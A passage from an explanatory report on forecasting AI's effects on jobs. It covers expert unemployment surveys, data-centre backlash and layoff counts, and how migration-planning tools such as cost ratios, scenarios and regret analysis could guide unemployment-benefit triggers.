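Labour force participation was 62.6 per cent in early 2025, and ageing accounts for part of its expected fall. The median economist expects unemployment of 5 per cent in 2030, or 6 per cent if AI progress is rapid. Both figures are far below the 10 to 20 per cent that Dario Amodei has warned of. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, AI experts expect unemployment of 8 per cent, while economists still expect 6 per cent.

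The unemployment rate may understate how many people AI pushes out of work. Economists' median forecast for labour force participation in 2030 is 2.2 percentage points lower with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, or about 6 million fewer adults in the labour force. Their unemployment forecast is one point higher, or about 1.6 million more people unemployed. If these forecasts are right, most of the people whom AI pushes out of work will stop looking for jobs, so the headline unemployment rate will not include them.

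The forecasts are also much more uncertain than the medians alone suggest. When the researchers pooled the economists' probabilities for participation in 2030 under rapid progress, the middle 80 per cent of the distribution ran from 53 per cent, which would be a collapse, to 64 per cent, which is above today's rate.

The economists who answered may not be typical. The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met the criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had selected for being well known. The survey form also showed past data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past trends.

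The wording of the scenario question is another difficulty, because it asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match in 2030, not simply which one would happen. In the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts repeatedly, the average expert's answer to a similar question was 23 per cent for rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first presented this figure as a probability, but the question had asked what share of panel members would choose that scenario.

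The share of a panel expected to choose a rapid-progress scenario can differ widely from the probability of that scenario. One expert may be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose it. Another may think there is a 23 per cent chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23, but the first is sure that most of the panel will reject the rapid scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the question, which was long and complicated. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

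LEAP also asked a narrower question that will be easier to score. Panel members forecast what share of new hires in 2026, 2030 and 2040 at 15 large technology companies would have a year's experience or less. The median expert expected the share to stay near its current low, and some gave AI as a reason.

### Whether they disagree about AI or about the economy

The groups hold similar views on how fast AI will progress. Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 at 61 per cent, AI experts at 62 per cent and superforecasters at 55 per cent. They differ more about the economic effects of rapid progress. If it happens, AI experts expect the economy to be growing by 5.3 per cent a year by 2050, while economists expect 3.5 per cent.

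The researchers also measured disagreement among the economists. They started from a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

They then split each part into individual forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. For growth in 2030, disagreement about the economy within a given scenario made up 16.1 per cent of the total variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.3 per cent. For unemployment, the figures were 15.3 and 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the rest was individual uncertainty. This result contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that forecasters mostly disagree about AI and not about economics.

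An example shows why the result came out this way. Suppose two economists both expect 6 per cent unemployment if AI progress is rapid and 5 per cent otherwise. One puts the chance of rapid progress at 10 per cent and the other at 50 per cent. Their overall forecasts are still close, at 5.1 and 5.5 per cent. Now suppose both put the chance at 14 per cent, but one expects 6 per cent unemployment if progress is rapid and the other expects 15 per cent. Their overall forecasts are then further apart, at 5.1 and 6.4 per cent.

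But if both believed that rapid progress meant 15 per cent unemployment, the first pair's forecasts would be 6 and 10 per cent, and their views of AI would matter most. The survey's result therefore depends on most economists expecting even very capable AI to have modest effects, and does not show that AI's pace is unimportant. Respondents to the LEAP survey in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than participants in the economists' survey had, yet their economic forecasts were much the same.

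The economists' most common reason for expecting small effects was delay, since electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and falling immigration, so some of their AI forecasts include a migration forecast. Berger likewise expects change to take years and probably decades, through a long series of sudden shifts in particular occupations. He is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 but lasting longer. With that definition, someone could eventually score his forecast, though he also advises against trusting any confident prediction about the job market, including his own.

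None of the survey's main economic forecasts will resolve before 2030. The first to resolve will be about policy.

### Protests, elections and restrictive laws

Upheaval can mean protest and violence, a change in how people vote, or laws that restrict AI. Someone who predicts "a backlash" without saying which kind can claim success if any of these happens.

*AI 2027* predicts an anti-AI demonstration of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026, amid widespread fear that the next AI systems will take people's jobs. A crowd count before the end of December can show whether it happened. Opponents of data centres demonstrated at Pennsylvania's Capitol on 6 October, but in a different city and partly over a different grievance. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy but described one possible future without giving this event a probability, so a miss would be weak evidence about their judgement.

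Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey said rapid AI progress could lead to social unrest or war, but the published results include no probability for either. The closest measure is life satisfaction, which averaged 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2024. Economists expected it to average 6.5 in 2030 if AI progress is rapid, a small decline that is hard to reconcile with widespread turmoil.

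Voters reacted to AI in 2026, mostly to its data centres. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that data centres became a central issue in some state and local races before the November midterm elections and hurt some candidates who had supported them. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of which went against development.

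The result is strikingly consistent, but the 41 places are not a random sample. Opponents have most reason to force a vote where they expect to win, and a town that welcomes a data centre may never hold a vote. Organised local opposition usually won once it reached the ballot, but that doesn't mean 98 per cent of communities would vote the same way.

Local votes have not yet led to broad restrictions on construction. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, wrote that "the AI buildout was on the ballot this year, and it lost", but that efforts before the election to slow construction had been temporary or had struggled to advance. She expects longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays.

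Participants in the economists' survey estimated the probability that the United States would adopt each of six new federal policies, or a similar one, by the end of 2026. The table gives the median estimates. The policy closest to a restrictive law is a tax on the electricity that large AI operations use.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 6.6% | 9.5% | 1% | 15% |
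| Guaranteed jobs | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Large federal programme to speed up AI | 15% | 20% | 5% | 23% |

If the year ends without the electricity tax, the superforecasters will have the best score on that question and the public the worst. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It would give the superforecasters 0.01² = 0.0001 and the public 0.15² = 0.0225. If the tax passed, the superforecasters would do worse, scoring 0.98 to the public's 0.72. A single question with a likely answer can't show who understands politics better.

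### Job losses, fear of job losses and electricity bills

Cameron attributes opposition to data centres partly to fear of unemployment, but also to electricity and water use, and describes data centres as a proxy for wider worries about the cost of living. The votes on data centres are therefore not a measure of anger about lost jobs. The motives also imply different forecasts, since opposition over high bills could fade if data centres paid for their own power, while opposition based on fear for jobs probably would not.

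Job losses attributed to AI are small. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted 121,401 announced job cuts for which employers cited AI in the first ten months of 2026. These were about a fifth of all the cuts it recorded, but they averaged about 12,000 a month, equal to less than 1 per cent of all American layoffs. In October, just before the elections, it counted 1,265. Announced cuts are not the same as layoffs, and employers may not give their real reasons. Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television workers, suspects that chief executives use AI as an excuse for cuts they already wanted.

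Fear is much more common. In an October survey by TIAA, a retirement services company, 40 per cent of respondents, and 51 per cent of those in Generation Z, said that AI at work threatened their retirement plans. Most of these people cannot have lost a job to AI. On this evidence, people in 2026 were reacting mainly to costs they already faced and job losses they expected.

Reacting to job losses before they happen can also prevent them. Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, writing for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, contrast a "runaway scenario" of widespread job displacement with one in which regulation and public scepticism slow adoption and keep the effects manageable. In the second, a warning of mass unemployment might look wrong in 2030 partly because people had believed it. It would then be hard to tell whether the warning had been mistaken or had helped prevent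 the losses. The AI Futures Project's forecast has the same difficulty, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown and the forecasters are campaigning for one.

### The record of conflict forecasting

Researchers have tried for decades to forecast political violence statistically, and their overall accuracy can look impressive. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) studied civil wars and collapses of democracy between 1955 and 2003. Their model used only a few variables and, two years ahead, distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80 per cent accuracy. Regime type was the strongest predictor.

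As with alerts for refugee surges, most of the warnings would still be false, because outbreaks are rare. If three of 160 countries become unstable in a given year, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of the stable countries and 80 per cent of the unstable ones, about one warning in 14 would be right. A foreign ministry could use the warnings to decide which countries to watch, but not to predict which will collapse.

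Conflict is easier to forecast where fighting has already begun. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 are in conflict. A year later, 18 of the 20 are still fighting and two of the 80 peaceful countries have started. A rule that repeats each country's status from the previous year is right for 96 countries but misses both new conflicts. Mueller and Rauh (2022) call predicting outbreaks in previously peaceful countries "the hard problem". They summarised more than four million newspaper articles by topic and used the results to estimate risk, because a record of past violence helps little where there has been none.

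Protest is more frequent than war, so forecasters have more cases to learn from. From November 2012, a system called EMBERS used news, social media and economic data to forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries, and an outside team scored the forecasts. Its developers reported in 2014 that it had beaten forecasts based on the usual frequency of protests, and had predicted the rise and fall in incidents during Brazil's protests of June 2013. Those countries had regular demonstrations, which provided data on the warning signs. Mass unrest over AI has no such history, so a forecaster would have to use evidence from protests about other issues, much as Dustmann's team used other countries' migration rates to forecast arrivals from Poland.

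## Preparing for job losses without a reliable forecast

Governments have to decide how much to spend on unemployment benefits and retraining before anyone knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. Migration planners have faced the same problem for decades. After testing 198 models, Bijak and colleagues advised researchers to stop "trying to do the impossible" by designing the best possible forecasting method, and instead work on how to make decisions with uncertain forecasts.

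### Ranking risks by uncertainty and impact

Bijak and colleagues propose a risk matrix that sorts types of migration by how uncertain they are and how much they affect public services. Long-term migration of British citizens has low uncertainty, and student migration has medium uncertainty. Asylum has high uncertainty and high impact, because arrivals depend on distant wars and every claim takes staff and money to process. The number of visas issued is just as uncertain but has less impact.

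The same exercise for AI might look like this. The ratings are illustrative.

| Type of job loss | Uncertainty | Impact | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline of routine office work | Low | Medium | Computers have been replacing this work for decades |
| Less entry-level hiring in exposed occupations | Medium | Medium | Payroll records already show it, but its cause and future course are unclear |
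| Cuts that single firms blame on AI | High | Low | Employers' stated reasons are unreliable, but the numbers are small |
| Mass layoffs of experienced office workers | High | High | Few have happened, but they would hit household incomes and tax revenue together |

Mass layoffs take the place that asylum has in the migration matrix. The high uncertainty of asylum claims was measured in the British backtest, where they produced the largest errors. But the rating for AI layoffs is only a judgement, because forecasts of them have no comparable record. High uncertainty also doesn't mean high probability. A disaster with a 2 per cent chance and one with a 40 per cent chance could share a cell, so the matrix can help a government decide what to study first but not how much to spend.

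### When preparing too little costs more than preparing too much

*Dealing with uncertainty in international migration predictions* (Bijak, 2010) recommends a method for choosing how large a migration flow to prepare for. The planner compares the consequences of underestimating the flow with those of overestimating it, then prepares for a higher number if underestimating would be worse and a lower number if overestimating would be worse.

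Suppose a state is deciding how many retraining places to fund. A missing place costs four times as much as an unused one, because someone who needs help doesn't get it. The state should keep adding places until the expected saving from the next one equals the expected waste. If p is the chance that the existing places will be enough, then:

4 × (1 − p) = 1 × p, so p = 0.8

Suppose that anywhere from 0 to 100,000 people will need a place, with every number equally likely, and that each unused place costs $1,000 and each missing one $4,000. The state should then plan for the 80th percentile, which is 80,000 places and has an 80 per cent chance of being enough.

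| Places funded | Average cost of unused places | Average cost of missing places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $12.5 million | $50 million | $62.5 million |
| 80,000 | $32 million | $8 million | $40 million |
| 100,000 | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |

Planning for the middle of the range is the most expensive of these choices, even though 50,000 is the best single forecast. One prediction can also justify different decisions for different users, as Bijak and Czaika point out in Migration Policy Practice. A college that can cancel courses cheaply might plan for the 90th percentile, while one that must hire permanent staff might plan for the median.

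The method needs a believable percentile, which is harder to get than a cost ratio. According to the OECD's *How should forecasts be presented to policymakers*, officials can read the 95th percentile of an annual forecast as a level that migration should exceed about once in 20 years, but only if the forecaster's intervals are well calibrated. In the British backtest, forecasts of European Union arrivals from 2003 were so overconfident that a planner who used their 80th percentile would have prepared for far too few people. The published figures for AI are even less suitable, because neither Goldman Sachs's estimate nor McKinsey's range comes with probabilities.

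### Scenarios of automation and migration

When nobody can supply credible probabilities, planners turn to scenarios. *Imagining alternative migration futures for the Pacific Island States* (Bruni and Su, 2025) describes a two-day exercise at York University in Canada on how migration in the region might look in 2050. Participants first listed what had driven migration in the past, and found that abrupt political and policy changes had mattered more than gradual trends. They then separated fairly certain influences, such as demographic change, from uncertain ones, such as other countries' migration policies, and plotted each by its likely impact. From these they wrote four contrasting scenarios. In one, other countries welcomed Pacific migrants, and the money migrants sent home helped the islands' economies. In another, migration routes closed, but the islands prospered from tourism and digital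 businesses.

A formal model can make such stories more consistent. *Uncertainty in Migration Scenarios* (Barker and Bijak, 2021) models how job automation might affect migration between two countries based on Germany and Poland. In the model, unemployed Polish workers can look for a job at home or in Germany. They compare wages, unemployment benefits and the chance of finding and keeping work, and can change their minds every quarter. A German firm can fill a low-skilled job with a German, a migrant or a robot, and treats all three as interchangeable. Robots cannot do highly skilled jobs.

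Barker and Bijak then changed one part of the model at a time and traced the effects. When the number of robots in Germany grew faster, fewer migrants came because firms had fewer low-skilled jobs to offer. Some incentive to move remained, since German wages were still higher than wages at home even after automation depressed them. More productive robots in Germany hardly affected employment, while more productive robots in the eastern country reduced employment there. A planner might infer from the fall in migration that automation in a rich country can also take away jobs that people from poorer countries would have moved for. A forecast covering only the rich country's own workers would miss this effect.

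These results have no probabilities or uncertainty ranges. Changing one thing at a time also leaves out the combination that worries Goldman Sachs most, a recession that arrives while employers are adopting AI. The assumption about skills is also outdated, because language models can do much of the work of programmers and analysts. A version for AI would have to let firms automate skilled jobs, and it might show skilled migration falling first.

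### Choosing a programme by its largest regret

A government that has a set of scenarios still has to choose a plan. Robust decision-making is a way to do this without agreed probabilities, by looking for a plan that does tolerably well in every scenario instead of one that is ideal for the most likely scenario. A common test is regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a scenario than the cheapest available plan would have.

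In this invented example, costs are in billions of dollars and include the harm to people who lose work and get no help.

| Programme | Low job loss | Medium job loss | High job loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and fixed | 1 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| Large and fixed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Expands on a trigger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

The small programme is the cheapest if few people lose their jobs. If many do, it costs 20, compared with 8 for the large programme, a regret of 12. The large programme's biggest regret is 7, which occurs if few people lose their jobs. The trigger programme never costs more than 2 above the cheapest plan, so a planner who wants to minimise the worst regret would choose it.

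Suppose the signal comes late, and the trigger programme expands only after most of the harm has happened. Its cost under high job loss rises from 10 to 20, and its maximum regret from 2 to 12. The large programme is then the best choice, with a maximum regret of 7. With a shorter delay, the trigger programme remains the best choice if its cost under high job loss stays below 15.

Comparing regrets seems to avoid any judgement about likelihood, but it can merely hide one. If low and medium job loss are equally likely and h is the chance of high job loss, both the late trigger programme and the small one cost, on average:

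3.5 × (1 − h) + 20 × h

This exceeds the large programme's cost of 8 only if h is above 27 per cent. A government that thinks high job loss has a 5 per cent chance may still prefer the large programme as insurance, but it should know that it is paying extra. The people who write the scenarios also have a lot of influence, since adding a more extreme one can change which plan comes out best. Bijak and colleagues therefore want scenarios to include at least a rough statement of likelihood. Even then, nobody can check a scenario's calibration unless it has a stated probability.

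### Proposals that use triggers

The most developed trigger proposals for AI job losses are changes to unemployment benefits. On 23 October 2026 Senate Democrats introduced a bill that would let people claim benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now, as Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Its sponsor, Ron Wyden, presented it as preparation for AI job losses, although AI is not part of the trigger. The bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits whatever the unemployment rate, and the federal government to pay the full cost of extended benefits.

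An earlier bill from Wyden and Michael Bennet of Colorado had more sensitive triggers. According to Senator Bennet's office (2025), extra weeks would begin when unemployment averaged 5.5 per cent over three months, or when it rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past 12 months.

The argument for automatic triggers is that Congress may not act when it needs to. Senator Bennet's office (2024) recalls that expanded benefits once lapsed while unemployment was near 10 per cent. But the extensions Congress improvised in the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009 compare well in hindsight with what common trigger proposals would have delivered.

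OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests going beyond unemployment benefits with cash, training and wage insurance that expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", but its outline does not name an indicator or a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged that many of the company's ideas would become politically viable only after very severe disruption. If so, Congress might adopt the triggers too late for them to be useful.

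Other proposals rely less on a signal. Many of the recent bills in Congress would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, the economist Robert Litan estimates the cost of a form of insurance for workers. These proposals resemble the crisis funds, spare capacity and insurance that Bijak and Czaika recommend for migration surges nobody can foresee. Like the large programme in the table, such reserves cost money in quiet years, but they are already in place when a warning fails.

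### How fast the triggers would respond to missing hires

If the labour force stays the same size, raising unemployment from its November 2026 level of 4.0 per cent to 5.5 per cent would take about 2.6 million more unemployed people, and reaching 8.5 per cent would take about 7.8 million more. The table shows how long each increase would take if AI prevented the same number of hires each month and everyone not hired stayed unemployed. Using a three-month average of the unemployment rate would add about a month to the times in the 5.5 per cent column.

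| Extra unemployed people a month | Half a point above the 12-month low | 5.5% | 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Never | 52 months | 155 months |
| 100,000 | 9 months | 26 months | 78 months |
| 250,000 | 3 months | 10 months | 31 months |

At 50,000 people a month, unemployment rises by only about 0.35 points a year. The 12-month low rises with it, so the gap between them never reaches half a point. A trigger designed to detect the start of a recession can therefore miss a slow decline in hiring. The last row shows roughly the pace at which unemployment would have to rise to reach 10 per cent by May 2030, the low end of Amodei's warning. The triggers work fairly well at that pace.

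Even this table is optimistic, because many people who can't find a job stop looking or take a worse one, and neither group counts as unemployed. Falling immigration could also hold the unemployment rate down by more than half a percentage point a year, enough to cancel the rise that should set off the trigger. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected 6 per cent unemployment in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. That would set off the 5.5 per cent trigger, but not the 52 weeks of benefits in Wyden's bill.

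Benefit claims would be a worse signal. They did not rise with unemployment in 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, and researchers blame differences between state rules. Graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim, so longer benefits would not help them even if the trigger worked. Wyden's bill also contains a jobseeker allowance, which would help more than longer benefits when employers cut hiring, if it covers people without a work history.

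A trigger could use hiring data directly. The ADP payroll records showed young people's employment in exposed occupations falling further behind, a trend not visible in national unemployment, but the records can't show how much of the gap AI caused. The OECD describes the same trade-off in migration, where well-checked data may arrive too late to use and fast data may be unreliable. A sensible compromise would be to respond to an early, uncertain signal with inexpensive steps, such as planning courses and contacting colleges, and to wait for firmer evidence before paying out large sums. The OECD also advises revising early warning models as often as monthly, whereas a threshold written into law may stay the same for decades.

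### Gaming, fraud and excuses for waiting

The national unemployment rate is hard for employers and claimants to manipulate, but a measure of disruption caused by AI would be easier, because someone has to decide what caused each job loss. Firms might blame AI for ordinary cuts if that got their staff extra help, or avoid mentioning AI if AI-related cuts were taxed. Britain's care worker visa had a similar weakness, since a sponsorship certificate was valuable whether or not the job existed.

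Limiting help to workers displaced by AI raises another problem, because strict eligibility rules leave out people who need help and loose ones pay people who don't. OpenAI has proposed temporary support for "industry-specific displacement". Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, whose strict rules kept many workers out. An opinion article in the New York Post, *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), warns that new AI programmes could repeat the fraud of a pandemic benefit scheme, and favours reforming the 90 or so existing means-tested programmes instead. A general unemployment trigger has the advantage that nobody needs to prove that AI caused a job loss.

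Officials can also use a wide range of forecasts as an excuse to wait. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026) and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* both argue that governments can act without knowing the scale or pace of AI job losses. Their case is stronger for measures that would help in any downturn, such as a 26-week minimum for unemployment benefits, than for expensive programmes that would be useful only if AI displaced millions of people.

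Agreeing in advance on a rule for weighing the harm from each kind of error makes the excuse harder to use. If the range in the retraining example were 25,000 to 75,000 people, the 80th percentile would be 65,000. With the wider range of 0 to 100,000, the middle is still 50,000 but the 80th percentile is 80,000. When preparing too little is the worse mistake, greater uncertainty is usually a reason to prepare more.

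### Whether these methods have worked for migration

The arguments for these methods are stronger than the evidence that they improve results. Bijak and colleagues call their risk matrix a stylised example and say their recommended process cannot guarantee smaller forecast errors, though they expect it to prevent some very bad decisions. They tested forecasting models but did not study governments that had planned with a matrix or a cost ratio.

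Bruni and Su describe scenario planning for climate migration as limited and largely experimental. Many participants in their exercise, who were on a summer course, at first imagined submerged islands and stateless populations but came to see migration as something policy could change. This shows only a change in outlook, since no government has yet acted on the scenarios and compared the results.

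Governments can also write scenarios without preparing for them. In early 2015 Schleswig-Holstein had firm plans for only about a third of the places that its own highest scenario for asylum arrivals would require.
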